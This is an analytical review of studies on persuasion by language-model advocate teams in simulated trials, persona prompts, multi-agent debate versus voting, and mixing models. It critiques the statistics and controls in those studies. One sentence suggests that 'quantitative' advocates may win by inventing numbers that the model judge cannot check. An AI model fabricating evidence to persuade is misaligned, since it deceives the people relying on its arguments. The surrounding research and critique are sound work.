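Quantitative defenders in the Gemini teams have the highest rating in the tables, 1923.4. In ordinary Elo, a player with that rating should beat a player rated 1500 about 92% of the time, but Siedler reports a win rate of 37.5% for these defenders. The best prosecution trait, charismatic with a single Gemini advocate, is rated more than 130 points lower but has a win rate of 63.8%.

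One reason is that traits are rated individually, while the judge rules for a whole side. If a quantitative defender's side has five other traits at 1500, its mean rating is only 1570.6. Weighting by confidence can add to the mismatch, since a win that the judge is certain about moves the ratings three times as far as a loss with zero confidence. But the weighting can explain only part of the mismatch, because even if every win were certain and every loss had zero confidence, a lone trait that won 37.5% of its trials would settle only about 100 points above its opponents.

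The 37.5% win rate may still be good for a defender. If the judge usually sides with the prosecution, other defenders might win only 25% of the same trials, but they might also win 40%. The tables don't include their win rates, so we can't tell how much the quantitative trait helps. The ratings also can't be converted into chances of winning, and a defence rating can't be compared with a prosecution rating.

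### Do uniform teams vary more?

Siedler takes the greater variation in uniform teams' results as a sign of "narrower strategic coverage", but he doesn't report the variance, the win rates by case or which teams were uniform. If he means teams whose members all share an archetype, only one of the 84 teams qualifies, and its results could vary because of its particular traits.

The claim is plausible, though. Suppose a folksy team wins 70% of its criminal cases and 30% of its civil ones, and a pedantic team does the reverse. A team that uses both styles equally might win 50% of each. Its results would vary less, but its overall win rate would be the same as theirs. The mixture is again only a hedge, since a client who knows the type of case can send the specialist team and have a 70% chance of winning. Averaging alone would lower the variance, so lower variance would not show that the styles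 strengthen each other.

### Quantitative and charismatic advocates

The trait results are more convincing than the composition results, because they compare traits within one condition, where the backend and the number of rounds are the same for everyone. Here is how often each trait comes first in the seven conditions:

| Trait | Prosecution | Defence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 3 | 6 | 5 |
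| Charismatic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Methodical | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tenacious | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Quantitative is the best defence trait in six of the seven conditions, including both Gemini ones. If all nine traits were equally good and the conditions were independent, the chance that some trait would come first at least six times is about 1 in 9,300. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for so many wins, though it can inflate the size of a winner's lead. The result looks solid, but it applies only to these ten cases and to judges that run on the same model as the advocates.

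It is less clear why the trait works. The case files contain so few numbers that a quantitative advocate may be inventing some, and the judge cannot check them. If so, the word "quantitative" would change what the advocate argues as well as how. Better material does seem to help. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), advocates given a summary of the real case's arguments won more often than the same model without one in all eight pairings, though mostly by small margins.

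The claim for the charismatic trait is weaker. Siedler writes that quantitative and charismatic appear most consistently among the winning defence configurations, citing his rankings of defence and overall results. Charismatic appears in neither ranking. The rankings list only the top trait in each condition, so charismatic may often have come second, but the published evidence for it is all on the prosecution side, where it comes first three times. Siedler had predicted that this trait would do well, and a trait chosen in advance would come first three or more times by chance only about 3% of the time. So charismatic prosecutors probably do have an advantage, especially with Gemini. His hypothesis was that the trait helps consistently, but the tables contain no evidence that it helps defenders.

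Evidence from simulated juries also suggests that emotional appeals are unreliable for the defence. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant appealing for sympathy. Most individual decisions stayed the same, but the statement made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models. It helped defendants most with Gemini 3 Flash and hurt them with both DeepSeek models.

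These statements also contained excuses and expressions of remorse, which some jurors took as admissions of guilt, so emotion alone does not explain the harsher verdicts. Wu therefore had a practising lawyer rate the emotional strength of each statement. Stronger emotion led to milder verdicts from a modest majority of the models and harsher ones from some others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. One Claude Haiku juror acquitted a defendant in a bribery case when there was no statement, but convicted him when there was one, noting that his "charismatic speech" did not outweigh the financial evidence. Wu's models are newer than Siedler's, and the speakers are defendants rather than lawyers, but the results make it unlikely that charisma helps with every judge.

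Siedler describes the remaining traits without giving figures. Transparent and methodical each come first somewhere in the tables, but the tables rate individual traits, and win rates for particular pairs are needed to support his claim that these two do well beside certain teammates. The word "provocative" could itself be part of the problem with that trait, since Keluskar and colleagues found that negatively loaded adjectives exaggerated the harm from a disagreeable personality. An advocate told to be "bold" might argue in much the same style and do less damage.

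The strongest trait result complicates the idea that mixed teams win. If quantitative is the best style for a defender, a mixed team would have to beat three quantitative advocates to show that its styles complement each other, and none of the published results includes that comparison.

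## Why might several styles persuade better than one?

Three quantitative advocates give the defence more of its best style, so a mixed team can beat them only if its other styles do something that extra quantitative speeches would not. Different appeals might settle different doubts in the judge's mind, or one speaker might make the judge more receptive to the next. A judge who hears several distinct voices agree might also treat them as separate sources, even if one model produced them all.

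Siedler's hypothesis about mixed teams relies on coverage. But coverage is the mechanism that least requires a team, because one advocate can be quantitative in one speech and charismatic in the next.

### What each mechanism predicts

Suppose the judge in the assault case has two doubts, one about who threw the first punch and one about whether John Doe was really afraid. A quantitative speech removes the doubt about the punch 60% of the time and the doubt about fear 10% of the time. A charismatic speech does the reverse. The defence gives two speeches, and each works or fails independently of the other. If the judge acquits only when both doubts are gone, two quantitative speeches win with probability

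$$(1-0.4^2)(1-0.9^2) = 0.84 \times 0.19 \approx 0.16,$$

and so do two charismatic ones. One speech of each kind wins with probability

$$(1-0.4 \times 0.9)^2 = 0.64^2 \approx 0.41.$$

The mixture wins more than twice as often as the best single style, so the styles complement each other. This advantage depends on how the judge decides. If removing either doubt is enough for an acquittal, the mixed and uniform pairs both win 87% of the time. If the judge cares only about the punch, two quantitative speeches win 84% of the time and the mixture wins 64%. If coverage explains the advantage, then mixing should help when a judge must be satisfied on several points and hurt when one point decides the case.

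This calculation doesn't depend on who is speaking. A team might still have a practical advantage, because a model told to be quantitative and charismatic at once may end up being neither. But a program could also avoid that problem by changing a single agent's prompt between speeches.

If speaking order matters, the same speeches should win more or less often in a different order. Siedler's results could easily hide such an effect, because his count of 84 teams ignores order and his judge reads only the closing summaries. An early speech can therefore influence the judge only if its effect carries into the summary or if it changes what the opponent goes on to argue. One agent can change its tone partway through a debate, but some contrasts may work better with two speakers, since a judge who dislikes the harsh one can still trust the other.

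Apparent independence exploits a sensible habit. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then three witnesses, each right 70% of the time, all support it. If they formed their views independently, the odds in favour of the claim are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7,$$

or a probability of about 93%. If two of them are just repeating the third, the probability is still 70%. For advocates, even 70% is too generous. They argue for whichever side the experimenter gives them, so their agreement is no evidence at all, and the mechanism can work only on a judge who overlooks this. It also needs several apparent speakers, although a program could create them by printing one agent's speeches under three names.

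The mechanisms therefore make different predictions about what would happen to a successful mixed team after each of these changes:

| Change | Coverage | Sequence | Apparent independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent gives the same speeches | No effect | Little effect, unless the contrast between speakers matters | The advantage disappears |
| The speeches come in a different order | No effect | The win rate changes | No effect |
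| The judge learns that one model wrote everything | No effect | Little effect | The advantage shrinks |

### Replies that combine logic, emotion and credibility

Some evidence for coverage comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters mark replies that persuade them with a delta symbol. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 2,262 posts on which at least one direct reply had won a delta. They paired each successful reply with a random unsuccessful reply to the same post, which made 3,016 pairs. They left out deltas that came only after further discussion, so each success came from a single reply.

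Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, then read the replies one at a time. Each model played the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. A ninth model, GPT-5.1, labeled each reply by whether it appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, such as the writer's experience or expertise. Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

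Replies that combined all three appeals were the most persuasive for both audiences:

| Appeals in the reply | Persuaded people | Persuaded models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, emotion and credibility | 57.08% | 65.93% |
| Emotion and credibility | 42.86% | 49.08% |
| Emotion alone | 41.67% | 24.34% |
| Credibility alone | 30.77% | 29.65% |

Because of the pairing, half of all the replies had persuaded the poster, so the benchmark for people is 50%. Replies with all three appeals make up 15.2% of the sample, so the other replies together succeeded 48.7% of the time. For the models, replies that used only logic succeeded 50.1% of the time, about 16 points below replies with all three appeals.

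The figures for single appeals are much less reliable, except for logic, which 40.9% of replies used alone. Only 1.0% of replies (about 60) used emotion alone, and 0.2% (about 13) used credibility alone. With only 60 replies, the margin of error on the 41.67% runs from roughly 29% to 54%, so people may respond to purely emotional replies as well as they do to the average reply.

Coverage predicts this pattern, but Chen and colleagues observed the styles rather than assigning them. Someone who combines a statistic, a personal story and professional experience may simply know more about the subject or write better. Comparing replies to the same post controls for the topic and the poster, but not for who wrote each reply.

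Length is another possible explanation. It was the strongest positive predictor of success for both people and models, and the rates for each combination of appeals are not adjusted for it. For people, the odds ratio for length was 1.46, apparently per standard deviation. The gap between three-appeal replies and the rest corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.40, so length could account for the whole gap if three-appeal replies were typically one standard deviation longer. A courtroom team has a fixed number of speeches, so unlike a forum writer, it cannot add an emotional appeal without giving up a logical one.

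Every reply also had a single author. If combining appeals does cause the higher success rate, one agent working alone can get the benefit, and the result doesn't show whether three agents would do better.

The models were also poor at predicting which individual replies had persuaded people. Chen and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies succeeded, these scores mean the models were right about roughly 54% and 59% of replies, compared with 50% by chance. The models agreed with one another considerably more, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548, so a style that persuades one model is more likely to persuade another model than to persuade people.

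People were more likely to be persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post (an odds ratio of 1.15), while models were less likely to be (0.91). If coverage works by bringing in new considerations, a human judge may reward it more than a model would. Words such as "we" and "our" had no reliable association with success among people but were associated with lower success among models (0.90), so a folksy advocate may do worse before a model judge.

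Chen and colleagues' second condition may be the closer comparison, because a courtroom judge is not defending an opinion of its own. The models in this condition were outside observers who predicted whether the poster would change their mind. All eight models became harder to persuade, and the success rate of every combination that included logic fell by 23.5 to 26.0 points. Replies that used all three appeals succeeded about 40% of the time, which was still the highest rate, and emotion alone still had the lowest.

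### Personas in debates without a judge

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) assigned personas to language models and examined which appeals followed. They used 131 everyday dilemmas about relationships, choosing ones where human raters had split evenly over who was in the wrong. They created 500 personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Each persona rated who was more to blame on a five-point scale.

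For each dilemma, Liu and colleagues selected 10 pairs of personas that disagreed and had each pair argue for up to five rounds. Both agents gave a new rating after every turn, and the debate stopped early if they converged. There were no teams or outside judge, so the two agents tried to persuade each other. The experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Results were similar for the first three, but Qwen3's often differed.

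The personas did produce different kinds of argument, which coverage requires. A model rated each turn for its use of logic, emotion and credibility. These are the average ratings for four of the personality types:

| Personality | Emotion, first turn | Emotion, last turn | Credibility, first turn | Credibility, last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High neuroticism | 3.49 | 3.23 | 2.62 | 2.48 |
| High agreeableness | 3.43 | 3.40 | 2.93 | 2.96 |
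| High conscientiousness | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.94 | 2.95 |
| Low agreeableness | 2.69 | 2.27 | 1.95 | 1.50 |

The gap between the most and least emotional of the ten personality types grew from 0.80 points in the first turn to 1.13 in the last. So the agents didn't drift into a common style, even though most of them used weaker appeals as the debate went on. Ratings for emotion generally fell most and ratings for logic least. Among middle-class personas, for example, emotion fell from 2.98 to 2.74 and logic from 3.44 to 3.33.

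These personality prompts were much stronger than Siedler's. The one for low agreeableness is a whole paragraph about distrust, selfishness and taking advantage of others, and a single word such as "pedantic" would probably produce smaller differences.

It is harder to say which personas were persuasive. Political ideology and personality affected the outcome most, and libertarian personas reached agreement most often. Liu and colleagues treat frequent agreement as a sign of persuasive success, but an agent can also reach agreement by giving in. They therefore report a second measure, the share of agreements in which an agent's final answer matches its original one. Personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion did better on this measure, although open and agreeable personas reached agreement more often.

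A stubborn agent can do well on the second measure without persuading anybody, because it only needs to wait for a more flexible opponent to change its position. Stubbornness does not help in this way in a courtroom, where the advocates never concede and the judge decides. The study shows that a persona can change both how an agent argues and how it listens, but only a change in how it argues could help a team before a judge.

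Liu and colleagues also reversed the order in which the two personas spoke and found no significant effect on agreement or confidence (p > 0.17 in every test). Because the personas were opponents, this is only weak evidence against an effect from the order of speakers on the same side.

### Several speakers and contrasting roles in human experiments

In experiments that the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty published in 1981, students heard one or three arguments from one or three speakers. Three speakers who each gave a different argument were the most persuasive, even compared with one speaker who gave all three. Harkins and Petty proposed that listeners think harder when a new speaker appears. Harder thinking helps only if the arguments are good, and extra speakers made messages with weak arguments less persuasive.

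Later experiments found that extra speakers prompted more thought only when the audience believed they were independent or had different perspectives. A team of advocates is openly on one side, so its members don't seem independent. The team might still benefit if a charismatic and a quantitative advocate seem to see the case from different perspectives. This is the best argument for using several agents instead of one versatile agent, but the evidence comes from human listeners, and the speakers they heard differed in what they argued, not in their style. More thought could also hurt Siedler's advocates, whose evidence consists of little more than labels, because a judge who thinks harder about a thin case may like it less.

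In negotiations, people seem to overestimate a team's advantage over a solo opponent. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) compared teams with solo negotiators. When at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, understood each other's interests better and made more total profit. Both teams and solo negotiators believed that the team had an advantage, but the outcomes did not support this. Private meetings between teammates did not increase the team's advantage.

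The gain in joint profit can't occur in Siedler's courtroom, where one side wins only if the other loses. The finding about private meetings is more relevant, because his advocates have no chance to confer. Thompson and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that conferring would have much improved any disappointing result, although planning a legal case is a different task from negotiating a deal.

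Brodt and Tuchinsky (2000), in *Working Together but in Opposition*, tested a team whose members used opposite styles, "good cop" and "bad cop". The bad cop is hostile and makes harsh demands, and the good cop is friendly and seems reasonable by comparison. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Good Cop, Bad Cop Negotiation Strategy*, the tactic was very effective at winning concessions, but only when the bad cop went first. Coverage cannot explain why the order mattered, because both orders used the same two styles.

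A good cop, bad cop tactic might fail with a judge. People negotiating with a bad cop have something to lose, so they may make concessions to the good cop to avoid a worse deal. A judge has nothing to fear from a harsh advocate, so the tactic could work only through contrast, by making a moderate speech sound more reasonable after an extreme one. An order effect also doesn't show that the pair beats two friendly negotiators, which is the comparison needed to show that the styles complement each other.

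The good cop/bad cop tactic may not need two people. In 1991 Anat Rafaeli and Robert Sutton described four versions of it, which the Harvard Program on Negotiation lists. In one, a single negotiator plays both parts, such as by switching from friendly to impatient. In another, the good cop warns that a tougher boss will take over tomorrow, so the bad cop never has to appear. These descriptions of what negotiators do don't show whether the solo versions work as well as the original.

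In a later laboratory experiment, *The Good-Cop and Bad-Cop Negotiation Approach* (2020), teams negotiated a deal that could benefit both sides. The good-cop/bad-cop tactic affected how much value they created and how they divided it. In a trial, the two sides can only compete over the verdict, so any effect on creating value would again be irrelevant.

### Dividing the work

Some successful debating teams give their members different jobs rather than different styles. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which was built for American policy debate, an eight-speech format in which one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. Debaters rely heavily on "cards", long quotations from published sources, and DeepDebater can search more than 3 million of them.

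Separate groups of agents write the plan, find evidence of the problem, explain why nobody is already fixing it and argue that the plan would work. Within each group, agents draft an argument, search for evidence and review the result. They repeat these steps until the reviewer approves the result or they reach a limit. All the agents run on GPT-4.1-mini.

DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated debates (85%) against opening cases written by people, with Gemini as the judge. With so few debates, the plausible range for its win rate is about 62% to 97%. The result does not seem to depend on the judge, since DeepDebater won 80% of the same debates with Claude as the judge and 83% with GPT-4.1, although the last figure is odd because 83% of 20 is not a whole number. Five experienced debate coaches also rated the quality of three DeepDebater arguments at an average of 4.32 out of 5, compared with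 3.65 for three human arguments.

Gemini's explanations often contained praise for the quality and density of the evidence and the thoroughness of the rebuttals. The system's line-by-line answers to the opposing case are a kind of coverage, but one achieved through content rather than style. Roush and colleagues compared the system with human work, so their results don't show how one agent with the same database would have done.

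The older system from Zhang and colleagues, which has a searcher, an analyzer, a writer and a reviewer, provides better evidence about the individual jobs. They removed one agent at a time and had the full team debate the reduced one 20 times. An automated judge awarded up to three points, both overall and for separate qualities such as the use of sources and language:

| Agent removed | Overall, full v. reduced | Sources, full v. reduced | Language, full v. reduced |
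|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2.12 v. 0.88 | 2.79 v. 0.21 | 1.54 v. 1.46 |
| Analyzer | 1.76 v. 1.24 | 1.83 v. 1.17 | 1.50 v. 1.50 |
| Reviewer | 1.93 v. 1.07 | 1.74 v. 1.26 | 1.67 v. 1.33 |

Zhang and colleagues write that removing the analyzer lowers the overall score from 2.12 to 1.76, but they misread their own table. Both numbers are the full team's scores, against two different opponents. The results show that removing the searcher does the most damage. The effect is largest on the score for sources, but the arguments suffer too. On the argument score, the full team beat the team without a searcher by 2.01 points to 0.99. Removing the searcher or the analyzer hardly changes the language score, and removing the reviewer changes it only modestly.

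The full team also beat a simpler system that used the same search engine, scoring 2.62 points to 0.38 when both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Organising the work therefore seems to help beyond the search, although the team's extra rounds of planning and revision also use more computation. A fair test would compare the team with a single agent that carries out the same steps one after another, using the same amount of computation.

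## Does mixing styles do as much as mixing models?

On questions with checkable answers, mixing styles helps much less than mixing models. Giving members different personas often makes a team worse. A team of different models usually does better than the average uniform team, but much of that advantage seems to come from having stronger members, and a vote among those models can produce most of it without a debate.

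Almost all of this evidence comes from cooperative debate, and it carries over to persuasion only in part. A prompt that makes a model reason badly will probably make it a worse advocate too, and two models that know different things may find different arguments for the same client. However, variety helps a cooperative team mainly because its members make different mistakes, which lets the majority outvote an error. Advocates don't vote, so they don't get this benefit. A style could also make an argument less logical but more convincing, which would hurt a cooperative team but help an advocate.

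### Nine answers, with and without a debate

A debate gives a model several attempts at a question, so it can beat a single attempt even if the discussion is useless. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* therefore gives debates and their controls the same number of answers. The study covers more than 5,500 runs on 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The researchers chose small models because frontier models already get nearly everything right on common benchmarks, which leaves debate little to improve.

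They set five tasks: 100 arithmetic expressions, 100 grade-school word problems, 100 academic multiple-choice questions, 100 commonsense questions and 40 biographies of computer scientists. In a standard debate, three copies of a model each answer the question once and revise twice. That makes nine answers, so the control collects nine independent answers from the same model and takes the most common one. These are the averages over all 23 models:

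| Task | Single agent | Debate | Vote among nine answers | Debate with varied personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| Word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 51.8% |

The biography scores are the share of checkable claims that a panel of model judges found correct. Voting doesn't work for biographies, so the control pools the claims from nine of them. This pooling accounts for part of the control's lead.

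Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on word problems, academic questions and commonsense questions. It tied with the vote on arithmetic, word problems and academic questions, and lost to it by 2.3 points on commonsense questions. The comparison with the vote slightly favors debate, which uses 3.4 times as many tokens in total and takes 1.6 times as long because agents reread each other's answers in every round.

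The choice of control matters just as much for personas. On the academic questions, a team with varied personas beats a single agent by 5.3 points but scores 1.3 points lower than in the same debate without personas. Researchers who compared the team only with a single agent could easily credit the personas for the gain.

Technical limits can also create score differences that have nothing to do with debate. Five of the models write such long reasoning that some transcripts filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. This left the agents no room to answer, and the scorer counted their blank answers as wrong. Debate initially scored 1.84 points below the vote, but the gap fell to 0.06 points when the researchers repeated the affected runs with a larger window.

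On a set of graduate-level science questions, the error favored debate instead. A token limit cut off eight models mid-reasoning, which hurt the independent answers most, and debate beat the vote by 3.2 points. With a higher limit, debate trailed the vote by 0.6 points.

### Measuring the variety of a team

To test whether variety among personas helps, the researchers first measured how similar the persona prompts were. They used the debating model's internal representation to convert each prompt, such as "You are a dread pirate captain", into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Two prompts have a similarity of 1 if their arrows point in the same direction and 0 if the arrows are at right angles.

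For a team of three, let the similarities between the three pairs be $a$, $b$ and $c$. The team's diversity is the determinant of the table of similarities:

$$D = \det\begin{pmatrix}1 & a & b\\ a & 1 & c\\ b & c & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2.$$

Geometrically, $D$ is the squared volume of the box that the three arrows span. It is 0 when the three personas are identical, because the box then has no volume, and 1 when their arrows are at right angles to one another.

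Suppose, with invented numbers, that a financier and an auditor have a similarity of 0.9, and that a pirate has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The team's diversity is then

$$1 + 2(0.9)(0.2)(0.2) - 0.81 - 0.04 - 0.04 \approx 0.18.$$

Replacing the auditor with a Zen master who has a similarity of 0.2 to both of the others raises the score to about 0.90. Replacing the pirate instead with a third money-minded character, so that all three similarities are 0.9, lowers it to about 0.03. So one pair of near-duplicates is enough to give a team a low score, even if its third member is very different.

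The study has 50 personas, which make 19,600 possible teams of three. The researchers scored how varied each team was, separately for each model, because personas that are similar for one model may not be for another. They then chose 11 teams per model, ranging from the least to the most varied, and had each one debate.

### What personas cost

Both extremes did worse than a debate without personas. The second column below comes from the averages in the earlier table:

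| Task | Three near-identical personas | Three most varied personas | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | −4.3 points | −2.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Academic questions | −4.2 points | −1.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Commonsense questions | −7.3 points | −4.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Biographies | −7.1 points | −3.8 points | 3.3 points |

The loss on commonsense questions was widespread. Ministral-3-8B fell from 72% to 39% when it had the most varied personas, but 18 of the other 22 models also did worse. The biography result is less certain, because the loss from personas was clear in the scores given by Google's Gemma but not in those given by either of the two OpenAI judges.

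The researchers call this loss a persona tax. They think that playing any character uses up some of a small model's limited capacity. They suggest that varied personas recover part of the loss because near-identical personas push every member towards the same mistakes, which a vote cannot remove.

Their data fit the second part of this explanation poorly. If varied personas led to more varied mistakes, members of varied teams should disagree more often in their first answers, but they did not. The particular characters may matter more than their similarity. The damage from individual personas differed by as much as 21 points. The researchers describe the least varied teams as evaluators who each judge everything by a single measure, such as a financier who cares only about return on investment. These teams may do badly because such personas are poorly suited to answering commonsense questions.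 The study did not test teams with three copies of the same persona, which would help separate the two explanations.

The personas were also deliberately strange, including a Zen master who speaks only in riddles, an infant who cannot yet speak and a sceptic whose sole purpose is to contradict the majority. The researchers also wrote 50 ordinary personas, such as a "meticulous analyst", but used them only for early calibration. Siedler's traits are closer to these ordinary personas, so a word such as "methodical" may do much less harm.

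Stronger models also lost less accuracy (the correlation between capability and the effect of personas was 0.46). Llama-4-Scout, the largest in the pool, did better with varied personas than without them, by three questions out of 100 on the academic set and two on the commonsense set. These are tiny gains from one model, but they make it risky to assume that varied personas would hurt DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

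Personas that describe useful working methods may even help. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas of this kind in *Group Perspective Matters*. For mathematics, one agent defines every variable and justifies each step, another looks for shortcuts, and the third breaks the problem into parts. For other questions, one checks facts against established knowledge, one eliminates wrong answers, and one reads carefully.

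Their main subject is DEAR, a system that learns which agents should read each other's answers and how random each agent's output should be. But they also ran ordinary debates with four kinds of team. The small uniform team had three copies of Qwen3-8B, and the mixed one combined it with LLaMA-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. The large uniform team had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the mixed one combined it with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Averaging the published scores for ordinary debate over four benchmarks gives:

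| Team | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 70.2% | 44.6% |
| One model, three personas | 71.4% | 48.5% |
| Three models, no personas | 77.4% | 60.9% |
| Three models, three personas | 79.0% | 63.0% |

The two columns use different benchmarks, so scores are only comparable within a column. DEAR raised the scores of all four kinds of team but didn't change their ranking.

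Adding personas to a single model improved the score on all eight benchmarks, four for each model size. If personas had no effect, that would happen about one time in 256. Still, the gains are small. With personas, the large models answered 11 more of 330 questions correctly, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. The average gain across their four benchmarks is higher, at 3.9 points, mainly because one benchmark has only 30 questions.

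These personas tell the model how to solve the problem, while a pirate persona only hinders it. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement with *Beyond Symmetric Agents* about personas. It may also mean the gain has little to do with variety. Three agents who all define their variables and justify each step might do just as well as the mixed team, but Wu and colleagues did not test such a team.

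A third kind of persona describes who an agent is. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) gave agents a gender, an age group, an ethnicity and a type of occupation. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two kinds of team. In a flat team, members discuss the question as equals and then vote. In a hierarchical team, a leader instructs the others and makes the final decision.

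Personas lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 points in hierarchical ones, but the effect depended on the task. They made flat teams worse at commonsense and social questions but better at recognising implicit hate speech, where knowing how a remark might sound to different people could plausibly help. On the commonsense questions, flat teams with more varied personas did somewhat better than those with similar ones, much as in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. The smaller effects call for caution because the paper marks every comparison as statistically significant, including one with a *t* value of −0.25, which is far too small to be significant.

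Muralidharan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate a sample of the teams' conversations for mutual understanding, coordination, reasoning, clarity and confidence in the final answer. In flat teams, personas raised all five ratings even though they lowered average accuracy. A model judge may therefore find a mixed team more persuasive even when it reasons slightly worse. This is only a hint, because GPT-4o rated discussions instead of choosing between two sides, and its ratings correlated only moderately with those of human experts (0.42).

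### When different models debate or vote

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also tested teams of three different models. The researchers sorted 19 of their models into strong, middling and weak, and built 80 teams that covered every combination of the three levels. No team had two models of the same generation from the same developer. Each team debated for three rounds. In the control, each of the team's three models gave three independent answers, for a total of nine votes.

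The debates reached 88.4% accuracy and the votes 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding. On a second set of questions, the difference was 0.93 points. Debate trailed voting most, by 2.87 points, in teams with one middling and two weak models. In teams of only strong models, debate was 0.44 points more accurate than voting.

Both sides of this comparison used the same mixture of models, so the 1.04-point difference measures the effect of discussion, not of mixing. Mixing models could still have a large benefit, as long as voting is enough to obtain it.

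But mixed teams were better than uniform ones at correcting early mistakes. When most members gave the same wrong answer in the first round, mixed teams overturned that majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. This is the closest the study comes to measuring persuasion, since one agent has to convince at least one of the other two.

A case from Wu and colleagues shows how this can happen. The question gives a physicist's estimate containing the factor $1/(4\pi)^6$ and asks how many loops the corresponding diagram has. One agent answered three. The other two read the exponent as the number of loops and answered six. After reading the discussion, one of the two worked out that each loop contributes a factor of $1/(4\pi)^2$, so six is twice the number of loops. It changed its answer to three, and the last agent did the same in the next round.

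Mixed teams overturn many wrong majorities but still lose to a vote, partly because the vote uses nine initial answers instead of three and so starts with fewer errors. Discussion can also spoil correct answers. In ten of the mixed teams, the initial answers gave the right result on 84.6% of questions, and three rounds of debate raised this to 87.4%. If debate had corrected 63.7% of all the initial errors and spoiled no correct answers, the gain would have been almost 10 points instead of 2.8. So either many of the initial errors were three-way splits with no majority to overturn, or debate offset much of its gain by spoiling correct answers.

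In ordinary debates among copies of Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues found that agents who were right but in the minority switched to the majority's wrong answer 22.5% to 51.4% of the time, depending on the benchmark. DEAR reduced this to 12.5% to 18.3%, partly by controlling which agents read which answers.

The difference between 63.7% and 42.9% may also be due more to the strength of individual models than to variety. When the majority of a uniform team is wrong, the question is often too hard for the model, so the remaining copy is unlikely to have a convincing argument for the correct answer. In a mixed team, the dissenter may be the best model on the team.

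*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) examined majority pressure using logic puzzles with four to nine characters. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies can do either, and the agents have to work out who is who from the characters' statements. The agents discussed one character at a time, so the researchers could see exactly when an agent changed its mind. When an agent was part of a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0% of the time. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one team. How often a team recovers from a shared error therefore depends a great deal on which models are in it.

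### Different members or stronger members?

In the DEAR study, mixing models raised the average score by 7.2 points for small models and about 16 for large ones, several times the gain from adding personas. But the uniform teams used only Qwen3-8B or Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 30 competition problems in one benchmark, three copies of Claude solved 16 and the mixed team solved 26. If GPT-5.4 can solve 26 alone, its presence would explain the whole difference. The study has no uniform GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek team to rule this out, so it can't separate the effect of variety from that of model strength. Siedler's tables have a similar problem, because the number of traits and the backend change together.

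DEAR's study also doesn't compare its mixed teams with a vote among the same three models, the control that debate failed to beat in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Where DEAR's study does include a vote, the two papers' results largely agree. With three copies of Qwen3-8B, ordinary debate and a vote on the first answers scored almost the same in mathematics (65.3% and 65.2%), and the vote scored higher on other questions (68.2%, against 65.5% for debate). The vote also used about an eighth as many tokens.

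A debate system called Heter-MAD isolates the mixing of models in a different way. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) first compared five existing debate methods with a single agent told to think step by step, using four models on nine benchmarks. No method was significantly better than the single agent in more than 14% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. The affirmative-versus-negative format from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* was never significantly better and was significantly worse in 78% of them.

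Zhang and colleagues then kept each method the same but drew the model for every response at random from a pool, so an agent could use one model in the first round and another in the second. They report that this improved all five methods. Because the format and the roles stayed the same, the gain must come from the models. But it could come from access to a better model rather than from mixing, since a random draw from a pool will usually beat a team made up only of the pool's weakest model.

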